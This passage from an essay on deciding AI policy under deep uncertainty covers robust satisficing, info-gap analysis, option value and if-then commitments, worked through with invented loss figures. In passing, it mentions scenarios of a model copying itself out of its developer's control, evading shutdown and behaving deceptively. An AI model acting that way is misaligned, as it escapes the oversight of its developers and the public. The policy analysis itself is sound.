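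The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed a related method called info-gap theory. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) describe the idea the two methods share. They advise people to ask what outcome would be good enough, then look for the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances.

Simon's satisficer stops searching early to save effort, whereas an analyst using robust satisficing compares all the listed policies. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that robust satisficing therefore needs a different justification from Simon's.

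### The procedure

An early RAND study of climate policy, which Mogensen and Thorstad use as their illustration, followed these steps:

1. **List the policies.** David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two.
2. **Vary the assumptions.** They built a model of an economy in which many different people decide what energy technology to use. They then chose 1,611 combinations of values for its uncertain quantities, such as how much energy costs slow economic growth.
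3. **Set a standard of acceptable performance.** They looked for policies with low regret across these futures.
4. **Find where each policy fails.** They searched for the conditions that decided which policy did well. The combination could beat the tax alone if people had varied preferences and the new technologies either became cheaper with scale or taught their users something.
5. **Revise and repeat.** Analysts look outside their sample for futures in which the favored policy fails, and use any they find to design a better one.

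Governments have used the method for real decisions. In 2012, RAND researchers helped the US Bureau of Reclamation test the management of the Colorado River, which serves 30 million people, against 23,000 possible futures, according to Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert*.

RDM does not always end with a recommendation. Lempert and his colleagues write that it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs, which the decision makers must weigh themselves.

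### What counts as a tolerable loss

For the three AI policies, the simplest version of the procedure varies only p, the probability that AGI comes soon. A policy is acceptable at a given probability if its expected loss there is no higher than some fixed standard. Suppose that standard is 50. Light oversight has an expected loss of 1 + 699p, so it is acceptable as long as p is no more than 49/699, or about 7%. The same calculation for each policy and for several standards gives:

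| Tolerable expected loss | No new rules | Light oversight | Strict limits |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | up to 0.2% | up to 0.14% | never |
| 50 | up to 5% | up to 7% | never |
| 360 | up to 36% | up to 51% | up to 20% |
| 400 | up to 40% | up to 57% | at every probability |

Someone who tolerates a loss of only 2 should prefer no new rules. If they tolerate a loss of 50, they should prefer light oversight, because it is acceptable over the widest range. The choice switches from light oversight to strict limits at about 377. At 400, strict limits win because they are acceptable even if AGI is certain.

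People turn to this rule because they cannot agree on p, but in this example choosing a standard has the same effect as choosing a value of p. With a standard of 50, the rule picks the policy that expected value would pick at a probability of 7%, the highest at which any of the three policies is still acceptable. With a standard of 400, it picks the policy that expected value would pick if AGI were certain to come soon. This happens because the expected losses of all three policies rise with p, and it may not hold in a larger problem.

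Someone therefore has to justify the standard. Anyone who proposes 400 is saying that society could tolerate losing 350 units to prevent something that was never going to happen. Many skeptics would reject that, and could also point out that 400 is exactly the worst loss that strict limits can produce. Analysts often adjust the standard after seeing how the policies perform, which makes it easy to pick one that suits the policy they prefer. Publishing the results for every standard, as the table does for some, makes this harder.

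The range of probabilities also needs justification. The table gives probabilities from 90% to 100% as much weight as those from 0% to 10%, although an AGI skeptic has already rejected the higher range. If a skeptic considers only probabilities up to 10%, all three policies meet a standard of 400, and strict limits lose their advantage. The expected loss under strict limits is never below 350, while under light oversight it never exceeds 71 in that range. Light oversight therefore meets any standard there that strict limits meet.

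The fourth step of the procedure is to look for assumptions that would make light oversight fail. With a standard of 50, light oversight does worse than having no new rules if its cost rises from 1 unit to more than about 15. It also does very slightly worse if it prevents no harm at all. A skeptic who supports light oversight should therefore watch what the rules cost and whether anyone acts on the incident reports.

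The fifth step is to revise the policy. Suppose lawmakers require more thorough testing, so that light oversight costs 5 units instead of 1 but reduces the loss if AGI comes soon from 700 to 500. The expected loss then stays within the standard of 50 as long as the probability of AGI soon is no more than about 9%. At the skeptic's estimate of 1%, the revision raises the expected loss slightly, from 7.99 to 9.95, but it lowers the expected loss if that estimate is far too low.

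Satisficing also doesn't account for how badly a policy misses the standard. At a probability of 20%, the original three policies all fail a standard of 50, so they count as equally bad, even though strict limits have more than twice the expected loss of light oversight.

### How wrong can the best estimate be?

Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts with a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate can be before a policy stops being good enough. His lecture notes, *Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020), introduce the analysis with the reliability of a beam under an uncertain load. The engineer needs a model of the system, a definition of failure, and a model of the uncertainty.

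A skeptic can do the same with AGI. Suppose they put the chance that AGI is near at 1% and tolerate an expected loss of 50. Adding no new rules stays acceptable until their estimate is 4 percentage points too low, and light oversight stays acceptable until it is 6 points too low. Strict limits exceed the tolerated loss even if the estimate is right. The skeptic would choose light oversight because it leaves the most room for error.

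*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 21* (2010) objects that info-gap cannot find the decision with the widest range of satisfactory outcomes, because it measures robustness only to small departures from a starting estimate. The worldwide ban from the regret tables is an example. With a standard of 400, the ban is acceptable at every probability above about 36%, which is 64% of the whole range, compared with 57% for light oversight. But an info-gap analysis that starts from 1% rejects the ban, because the ban is unacceptable at 1%.

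Whether this is a defect depends on how well supported the estimate is. A skeptic with good reasons for 1% may be glad that the method gives little weight to a policy that works only if they are badly wrong. But if the 1% is a guess, the skeptic has little reason to base the analysis on it.

### A village and its lake

In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) used a simple computer model to compare robust strategies with optimal and precautionary ones. In the model, the people of a village beside a clear lake want economic development, which will add phosphorus to the water. If the phosphorus rises above a critical concentration that nobody knows exactly, the lake will suddenly turn cloudy, perhaps permanently.

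*Lab 4* (2025), the instructions for a lab in the university course ENGS 199.20, explains the model and rebuilds part of it. Each year the lake retains 20% of its phosphorus and receives about 0.1 units from natural sources, plus whatever the village adds. When phosphorus is at or above the critical level, recycling within the lake adds another 0.25 units. The villagers gain 1 from each unit of pollution and lose 10 for each year of cloudy water. A strategy specifies how much pollution they allow at first, how fast it may increase, and how large a safety margin they keep as they learn more about the critical level.

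In the course's version, the best evidence puts the critical level near 0.8, but it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. If the villagers trust the evidence completely, their best choice is Strategy A, which starts with 0.31 units of pollution a year. If the critical level is really 0.3, Strategy A ruins the lake within a year, as the concentration rises from 0.125 to about 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.31 = 0.435. Stopping all pollution after that would not save the lake, because natural inflow and recycling alone would keep the concentration near 0.44.

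Strategy G is much more cautious and starts with only 0.01. The course simulated both over 100 years, with later benefits and costs discounted by 3% a year:

| True critical level | Value of Strategy A | Value of Strategy G | Regret from the worse choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 | 293 |
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 8 |

These values come from the course, whose instructor guessed the settings of Strategy G from a graph and could not fully reproduce the original results.

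Lempert and Collins used several definitions of a robust strategy. One uses an average, weighted by confidence in the evidence, of a strategy's regret if the best evidence is right and its regret in the worst case. With the course's two cases, the villagers should choose Strategy A only if they think the evidence is at least 37 times as likely to be right as wrong, which means being more than 97% confident in it.

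A second definition is satisficing, which here counts regret of up to 12 as acceptable. In the course's simulation, Strategy G meets this standard at every critical level tested, while Strategy A fails when the level is below 0.6. The instructor calls the cutoff arbitrary, but it has little effect on the choice here, since any cutoff between 8 and 293 separates the two strategies in both cases shown in the table.

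The third definition favors strategies that keep options open. Lempert and Collins found that all three approaches led to similar strategies, which kept the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its shortcomings. They concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to an optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough. A later study of a similar lake, *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, also found that the strategy with the highest expected utility did far worse once the assumptions behind it became deeply uncertain.

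The lake is good evidence for precautions that sacrifice little, since Strategy G gives up 8 units in one case to save 293 in the other. In the invented AI table, light oversight saves even more relative to what it gives up, but strict limits save much less relative to what they give up, so a skeptic who rejects strict limits is not making the villagers' mistake.

Deep uncertainty can also make people less cautious. *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* describes earlier work on a rational decision maker who doesn't know the lake's critical level. As the uncertainty grows, this person at first pollutes less, but may go back to polluting heavily when it grows further, because they no longer know whether holding back would make any difference. Skeptics who doubt that anyone knows how to make AGI safer reason similarly.

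### A rule of rational choice or a useful method?

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing tells people what it is rational to choose, or is only a procedure that tends to work well. If it is only a procedure, its supporters need evidence that it leads to good decisions. Such evidence hardly exists for long-term policy, because tools such as robust decision making (RDM) are recent and the results of the decisions take decades to appear. Studies of RDM have mostly examined how officials use the tools and what they think of them. Lempert and his colleagues agree that researchers need to test empirically whether RDM improves decisions.

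Mogensen and Thorstad argue that even if traditional forecasting has often failed under deep uncertainty, that doesn't favor RDM over any other alternative to forecasting. They therefore look for a reason to accept robust satisficing in principle.

The reason they find most appealing is that a policy that is best according to one estimate can be terrible according to others that fit the evidence equally well. This is a problem for the philosopher John Broome's advice that people who lack firm probabilities should make the best estimates they can and then maximize expected value. A skeptic whose best guess for AGI soon is 0.2% would, on this advice, oppose light oversight, because doing so reduces expected loss by 0.4 units. But if 5% fits their evidence equally well, opposing oversight increases expected loss by 14 units at that probability. It seems unwise to ignore the 5% just because the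 best guess fell below the break-even probability.

Mogensen and Thorstad then raise a problem for the rule. To say that one policy is acceptable across more of the reasonable probabilities than another, an analyst has to measure how many there are, and that measure looks like a probability assigned to probabilities. Leonard Savage, who proposed minimax regret, pointed out that these second-level probabilities can be averaged into a single ordinary one. If every value of p from 0% to 100% gets equal weight, the average is 50%, so an analyst who refused to name a probability has effectively set p at 50%.

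Mogensen and Thorstad's possible answer is that none of the probabilities in the range has to be the correct one. If the evidence supports nothing more precise than "between 0.1% and 5%", then that range is the right description of what a person should believe, and measuring part of it is not the same as estimating how likely the truth is to lie there. They are not sure this will persuade everyone. Analysts who count futures instead of probabilities, as is usual in RDM, can't give this answer, because exactly one future will happen.

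Someone who accepts the case for robustness could still ask why we should choose a policy that is good enough under many assumptions rather than one that is best under many. Mogensen and Thorstad answer with an analogy to elections, in which each reasonable probability is a voter and each policy is a candidate. Choosing the policy that is best under the most probabilities resembles plurality voting, in which everyone votes for one candidate. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

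Plurality voting can split the vote between similar candidates. In the running example, light oversight is the best policy from 0.33% to 54%, so it beats strict limits by 53 votes to 46, counting each percentage point as one vote. Suppose lawmakers write a second version of light oversight, with losses of 3 and 692 instead of 1 and 700. The original is then best only up to 20%, and the new version is best from 20% to 54%. They get about 20 and 34 votes, so strict limits win with 46. Approval voting avoids this because a voter who accepts one version can also accept the other.

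This protection depends on a fixed standard. RDM analysts usually define "good enough" by regret, so adding a worldwide ban to the list of policies can change their results, as it can with minimax regret. If regret of up to 300 is acceptable, light oversight passes in both futures and every other policy passes in only one. Light oversight loses that lead once the ban is on the list. If the standard were a limit on expected loss instead, adding the ban would not affect whether light oversight is acceptable.

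Lempert and his colleagues prefer to measure regret because decision makers want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters more to keep irrelevant options from affecting the choice. Their other reason for rejecting regret bears on AGI. Regret would be zero in a catastrophe that nothing could have prevented, so a fixed standard is a better measure when the main aim is to avoid disaster.

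They stop short of endorsing the rule. Approval voting may be better than plurality voting, but some voting systems that need no standard of acceptability may be better than both. The analogy gives a skeptic a reason to fix the standard in advance but doesn't help them choose between 50 and 400.

### Stress-testing AI policy

Writers on AI policy have begun to borrow these methods. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that policies built on forecasts fail under deep uncertainty because people either cannot agree on the forecast and do nothing, or trust it and are unprepared when it is wrong. Leading AI companies have promised to add safeguards when their models reach certain abilities, but Mengesha finds that these promises cover decisions inside one company and barely address crises that involve several. In one such crisis, a model copies itself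 out of its developer's control but proves unable to improve itself.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. An authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do in each scenario and what would trigger those actions. Reviewers would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also have to post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. The proposal suits a society that disagrees about AGI, because people can say how they would respond to a scenario even if they disagree about how likely it is. A skeptic might object to the bonds, but filing a plan should be about as burdensome as other forms of light oversight.

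*Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) comes closer to a working stress test. It tests all of a university's relevant existing rules against hypothetical AI systems of steadily increasing ability, using explicit criteria to identify when the rules stop working. It doesn't forecast whether such systems will arrive. A legislature could examine New York's RAISE Act the same way by asking how capable a model could become while staying below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations.

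Other researchers run exercises with people instead of using documents. Rich Girven reports that his team ran 52 two-hour exercises in a year, each asking policymakers, technologists and business leaders to respond to one of nine AGI crises. The exercises show where officials hesitate and what powers they lack, but they cover far fewer futures than the 23,000 in the Colorado River study. For national strategy, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends measures to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes. Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to robustness when they argue for resilience.

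*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and recommends testing regulations in models before adopting them. But a useful model is hard to find. Lempert and Collins wrote the equation for their lake themselves, and the villagers were uncertain mainly about one number in it. No one has a comparable equation for how a duty to report incidents changes the chance of an AI disaster. Running a model thousands of times with different numbers can show which numbers matter, but not whether the model omits something important, such as a rival country's reaction to the rules.

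## Option value: keeping later choices open

In the running example so far, society chooses one policy and keeps it. But legislatures can also start with light oversight and tighten it later if AGI begins to look close. Option value is the worth of keeping such a choice open until people know more. It doesn't always favor regulating now, because rules can be as hard to undo as the harm they are supposed to prevent.

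### The value of waiting to learn

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher introduced what is now called quasi-option value, the value of the information people gain by putting off an irreversible decision. Claude Henry developed the idea in the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that a government can either preserve or clear for farming. The government knows what the farmland would be worth but not what the forest contains, and it cannot restore the forest after clearing it.

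Suppose farmland is worth 60 in each of two periods (all numbers here are invented). The forest is worth 20 in the first period. In the second, there is a 40% chance that someone finds valuable genetic information in the forest, making it worth 200, and a 60% chance that it is still worth 20. The government will find out which value is correct before the second period starts.

- Clear now: 60 + 60 = 120
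- Preserve for good: 20 + (0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 20) = 112
- Wait, then decide: 20 + (0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 60) = 136

In an ordinary cost-benefit study, the government compares only the 120 and the 112, and concludes that it should clear the forest. Waiting is worth more than either, at 136, because the government then clears the forest only if it turns out to contain little of value. The quasi-option value is 16, the difference between 136 and the 120 the government could get by committing today.

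The argument works for someone who maximizes expected value and has no special dislike of risk. But if the government will know no more about the forest in the second period than in the first, it gains nothing by waiting.

Few researchers have measured how large quasi-option value is. The OECD cites a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. It mattered a great deal in a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, where people valued the chance to learn for a year at more than 75% of what they would pay for the cleaner water.

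### Two things that are hard to undo

An AGI skeptic can apply the forest example to AI in two opposite ways. Nobody can recall a powerful model once strangers have copied it, so releasing one resembles clearing the forest, and society should go slowly while it learns. But strict limits are hard to reverse too. If a country stops frontier training for ten years, its researchers move elsewhere, and patients who needed a delayed medicine never get those years back. Companies that hold licenses also have a reason to defend the licensing system after it is no longer needed.

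Climate economists argued about the same problem in the 1990s. A society that expects to learn more about warming may want to emit less today, because it cannot take the gases back out of the air. Kolstad (1996) pointed out in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* that such a society may also want to invest less in pollution control, because it cannot recover the money if the equipment turns out to be unnecessary.

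Some economists had concluded that the prospect of better information is a reason to cut emissions more now. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet the standard conditions for that conclusion. When they added learning to an empirical model, they found that for most parameter values, society should cut emissions less now if it expects better information later. Saphores and Carr found that when uncertainty is low, the two irreversibilities favor opposite choices and there is no simple rule, but when it is high enough, society should curb emissions immediately.

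The second irreversibility can matter a lot in the running example. Suppose light oversight has a small chance of hardening into strict limits that nobody manages to repeal. A skeptic who puts the chance of AGI soon at 1% gains about 2 units from light oversight but would lose about 342 if it hardened, so a 0.6% chance of hardening is enough to cancel the gain. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by giving the rules an expiry date, although the rules may then come up for renewal in the year they are most needed.

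Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, give skeptics a different reason to act. They consider a skeptic who doesn't know whether greenhouse gases or something natural, such as the sun, is warming the planet. Holding emissions steady may never settle the question, but cutting them would show whether warming slows, and so whether the gases are the cause. Raising emissions would be just as informative, but nobody could undo the damage, so the skeptic should favor cuts. Van Wijnbergen and Willems show that such a skeptic may even want tighter limits than someone already convinced that the gases are the cause. They give acid rain as a precedent. In the 1960s, people disputed why Norway's lakes were turning acidic, but governments cut sulfur emissions drastically anyway. The acidity fell after several years, which left little doubt about the cause.

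This reasoning is harder to apply to AI. People can learn what emissions do by cutting them, but pausing training does not reveal what the next model could have done. People have learned most of what they know about AI's abilities by building more capable systems. A skeptic can still prefer measures such as incident reports and independent tests, which produce information without committing anyone to a pause or a faster pace.

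### Adopting a risky technology slowly

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a model of how fast an economy should adopt a promising technology while it learns whether the technology is dangerous. They make four main assumptions:

- Each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster.
- The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. At first, nobody knows whether a disaster is coming.
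- A disaster harms every sector that is using the new technology, and does more harm the more capable the technology has become. Some of those sectors cannot switch back.
- Society learns only by seeing time pass without a disaster, and it learns at the same speed however many sectors have switched.

Let μ be the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and η the chance that a sector could not give up the technology afterward. A sector should switch when:

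extra output per year > μ × λ × η × (total future loss from being stuck)

Every year without a disaster lowers μ, and the extra output from the new technology grows as its lead widens. Sectors therefore adopt it one by one, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once people are fairly sure no disaster is coming.

Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration starts with a 20% chance of disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. The disaster would cause damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Learning is slow under these assumptions, with 20 years without a disaster lowering the estimated chance only to about 8%. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, it should take about 40 years to reach every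 sector. If it grows 1.8 points faster, it should take almost 60.

A more capable technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. It does more damage when people misuse it, and most of the benefits of rapid growth come far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

A skeptic would probably start with a lower probability of disaster. If we put 1% into the formula instead of 20% and change nothing else, the new technology should reach every sector after about 9 years with the slower growth and 15 with the faster. But Acemoglu and Lensman's disasters include disinformation that harms democracy, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks, so doubting that AGI is near is not enough to justify the 1%.

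Without regulation, companies will adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector would correct this. Regulators who know too little to set such taxes could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe, and allow it elsewhere.

Other assumptions would weaken or reverse these results. If a disaster would cause less damage than the value of the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner, though still gradually. If regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption may be best. The most disputed assumption is that learning about harms does not depend on using the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans finds that if regulators learn about harms by watching people use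 AI, faster adoption is generally better, because regulators can discover problems and respond to them sooner.

Gans's argument suits gradual, repairable harms, such as bad teaching by a tutoring program. It is weaker for irreversible harms, since discovering them quickly doesn't help much. It also matters less where testing can reveal the danger before the public uses the system.

A regulator may not know which kind of learning to expect. Koh and Sanguanmoo, in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), look for the rule that works best when the learning process is as unhelpful to the regulator as possible. They also take into account that laboratories learn first and may have little reason to report truthfully. Their answer is a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard cap on experimentation. This approach applies maximin to the learning process and has maximin's weaknesses.

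### What a warning is worth

To add learning to the running example, suppose that if AGI comes soon, light oversight gives a usable warning with probability q. A warning is usable if someone notices the danger, officials believe it, and they act in time. A usable warning cuts the loss from 700 to 450, which is still 50 more than with strict limits from the start because the response comes later.

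The average loss from light oversight if AGI comes soon is then 700 − 250q, and the break-even probability between light oversight and no new rules becomes:

p = 1/(301 + 250q)

This threshold is 0.33% if a warning never comes, 0.23% if it comes half the time, and 0.18% if it is certain. The possibility of a warning strengthens the case for light oversight, but someone who puts the chance of AGI soon at 0.1% should still oppose the rules, even if a warning is certain.

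For a skeptic at 1% who expects a usable warning half the time, the warning is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 250 = 1.25 units. Light oversight was already worth about 2 units to this skeptic, so that is a substantial addition. But the same system may also raise false alarms. Let f be the chance of one if AGI is not coming soon, and suppose that each leads to strict limits at a cost of 350. The gain disappears when:

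0.99 × f × 350 = 1.25, so f is about 0.36%

A warning system is therefore worse than no warnings if it would raise a false alarm in more than about one in 280 futures without AGI. At that rate, about 58% of alarms are correct. The requirement is strict because the skeptic starts with such a low probability of AGI. An alarm has to be roughly 140 times as likely when AGI is coming as when it isn't.

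The tolerable rate of false alarms depends heavily on what officials do after an alarm. If they could discover the mistake and lift the limits after losing 35 units instead of 350, that rate would be ten times higher, about 3.6%. A skeptic who supports oversight for early warning should therefore want the first response to be temporary.

The estimate of q is also questionable. If people have a 70% chance of noticing the danger, a 70% chance of believing it once they notice, and a 70% chance of acting in time once they believe it, the chance that they do all three is only 34%. The warning is then worth about 0.86 units.

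### Rules that wait for a trigger

A conditional rule is written now but binds only if a stated capability or event appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains one form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if an AI model can do X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay releasing or even developing the model until they are.

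In Karnofsky's main example, X is the ability to guide a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model's help would have to give them a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%. A developer whose model can do this may release it only if even determined users reliably fail to get such help from the released version. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not even store the model.

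Karnofsky presents these commitments as a compromise between people who disagree about timing. Those who expect the dangerous ability soon also expect the safeguards soon. Those who expect it in the distant future, or never, can assume they are agreeing to little more than some tests. In the running example, strict limits that start today have an expected cost of 350 units. If the limits bind only after a trigger is met, the expected cost falls to 0.35 units for someone who thinks the trigger has a 0.1% chance of being met.

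Karnofsky's trigger, however, requires expert-level help in one dangerous field, which a model could provide long before it matched people at nearly all cognitive work. Someone who is confident that AGI is far off therefore has no particular reason to be confident that this trigger won't be met.

Vague wording can make a conditional rule useless. In 2024, Google DeepMind's policy listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards, but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards a capability required. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as AI that exhibits what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior. The post argues that AI models have since met or nearly met these triggers, so companies should pause. A skeptic could reply that "what looks like" deception includes much harmless behavior.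 To prevent such disputes, the people who write a rule could name the test and the score that triggers it before anyone has seen the results.

Detection can also come too late. Testers may miss an ability because they gave the model poor instructions or too few tools, although they can overestimate a model that has memorized similar problems. The most informative experiment would give novices harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of making a weapon, and compare those who have AI help with those who don't. Such experiments are slow and expensive, so testers mostly ask the model questions about chemistry and biology instead. To allow for missed abilities, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, which means requiring the safeguards once tests suggest that the ability is near, but this will cause more false alarms. For the skeptic at 1%, raising q from 50% to 90% is worth 1 unit, and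 an extra 0.29 percentage points of false alarms would cancel that gain.

Even if the alarm is clear and early, a company may no longer want to keep its promise, because by then it may have spent billions on the model, with customers waiting and a rival close behind. Karnofsky says early voluntary commitments can include an escape clause, which lets a company abandon them if a developer that hasn't made the same promise is close to building something more capable. Such a clause is most likely to apply when the danger is greatest. He doesn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large profits, and thinks the system will eventually need regulation and probably international coordination.

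*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would extend the approach to countries. One critic asks whether the plan is to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". A law or treaty is harder to abandon than a company's promise, but a legislature can repeal a law when it sees the trigger approaching. Conditional rules also need an identifiable moment to take effect, so they do little about harm that accumulates through many small incidents.

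### The dispute over waiting for evidence

Scholars disagree about how much evidence lawmakers should have before they act. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt measures that commit society heavily. They also want a blueprint that would amount to a set of conditional rules, matching possible policy responses to conditions that may arise, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm.

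Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Researchers can more easily document harms that are measurable and have happened before, and AI companies control much of the other evidence. They compare this to the long delays in regulating tobacco and fossil fuels, when industries demanded more proof to put off action. They think AI regulation should first aim to produce the missing evidence.

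In the forest example, waiting was worthwhile because the government was sure to learn the forest's value and the forest would still be standing when it did. A regulator who waits without requiring companies to disclose anything may know little more in five years, and the harm may happen before then. This is a good reason not to demand strong evidence before adopting light oversight, because a regulator would get much of that evidence through the oversight itself. It doesn't justify strict limits, which commit society heavily and are the kind of policy for which Bommasani and colleagues set their high standard.

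### RAND's plan to keep every option open

In September 2026, RAND published a national strategy based on option value, which it calls "Freedom of Action". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes it in his newsletter, *Import AI 473* (2026). The strategy starts from five things that nobody knows:

- how soon AI will become so dangerous that its benefits aren't worth the risk
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably
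- whether countries can agree to restrain AI development
- whether one country could gain a decisive lead
- whether governments can suppress AI programs at home or in rival countries

Depending on the answers, the United States might want strategies as different as a global moratorium, joint development with China, and acceleration with few constraints. RAND also includes a last resort in which the country builds self-sustaining settlements hardened against AI-enabled threats. It recommends putting off the choice and investing in what several of these strategies would need, such as ways to monitor computing power at home and abroad, technology for verifying future agreements, officials who know how to regulate AI, and emergency plans.

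According to Clark's summary, RAND thinks the case for faster development is stronger if danger is not close. A skeptic could therefore favor acceleration today and still support many of these preparations, in case danger is closer than it seems. But Clark's main conclusion is that keeping the options open is expensive. A skeptic at 1% should ask of each purchase, as of a warning system, how likely it is to be used and how much it would then help.

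Some options also interfere with one another, so a government cannot keep every choice equally open. For example, if the United States prepares to destroy foreign AI programs, China may become less willing to join a shared one. An earlier RAND strategy by Frelinger and Mueller would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and preserve long-term choices. It avoids part of this problem because it tries neither to win the race to advanced AI nor to restrict its pace.

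### Whether people learn in time

All of these plans assume that people will change their minds when the evidence changes. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes a study of how readily they do so, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The study brought together 11 skeptics and 11 worried participants who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The worried participants, many of whom work on AI risk, were experts suggested by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by members of the effective altruism movement.

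Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The estimates hardly converged:

| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Even the drop from 25% to 20% was therefore not mainly due to argument. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement either.

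The skeptics expected very capable AI to come eventually. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, slightly above the worried group's 88%. The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

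Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Waiting until 2030 would therefore probably not bring the two sides to agreement.

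New evidence can also be informative without changing what anyone should do. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates how informative a good question could be with a skeptic whose probability starts at 1% and would rise to about 3.4% if a certain sign appeared, or fall to about 0.4% if it didn't. If these were probabilities of AGI soon in the running example, light oversight would be the best policy at all three, since it is best anywhere between 0.33% and 54%. This skeptic would gain nothing by postponing light oversight until the answer is known, and would need far stronger evidence to accept strict limits.

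Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the research as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025). The project was small, and its organizers chose participants because they disagreed, so they may be unusually hard to persuade. Participants may still change their minds in response to events, even though eight weeks of discussion did not persuade them. The skeptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. Superforecasters on the institute's separate panel have already raised their forecasts of AI's effects.

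Some of the skeptics in the 2023 project didn't think policy had to wait for agreement. One said a 1% risk was high. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity the same way they would to a 25% chance, because both were far too high to accept.

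## Skeptics who support regulation because of present harms

Many skeptics who support AI regulation want rules against harm that AI is already doing. They support a measure if the harm it prevents outweighs its drawbacks, so they don't need to start by asking how likely AGI is. If the measure also protects against AGI, they get that protection without accepting further drawbacks.

### Why the probability of AGI drops out

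The table of losses leaves out harm from existing AI. If light oversight prevents 2 units of that harm, as in the earlier example of a no-regret policy, then light oversight does better than no new rules in both futures and so dominates that option. Nobody then has to estimate the probability of AGI, or choose a rule for deciding without an estimate, to prefer light oversight to no new rules.

A smaller benefit helps too. If light oversight prevents b units of present harm, it has a lower expected loss than no new rules whenever:

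p > (1 − b)/301

When b is 0, the break-even probability is the original 0.33%. It falls to 0.17% when b is 0.5, and once b exceeds 1, the cost of the rules, they are justified whatever the chance of AGI soon. A skeptic who puts that chance at 0.1% would oppose light oversight if b were 0, but should support it if the rules also prevent 0.7 units of present harm.

The argument still depends on an estimate of how much present harm the rules prevent, though people can at least check that estimate against accidents, complaints and court cases. Light oversight dominates having no new rules, but not strict limits, which lose less if AGI comes soon (400 against 698).

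### Marcus on unreliable machines

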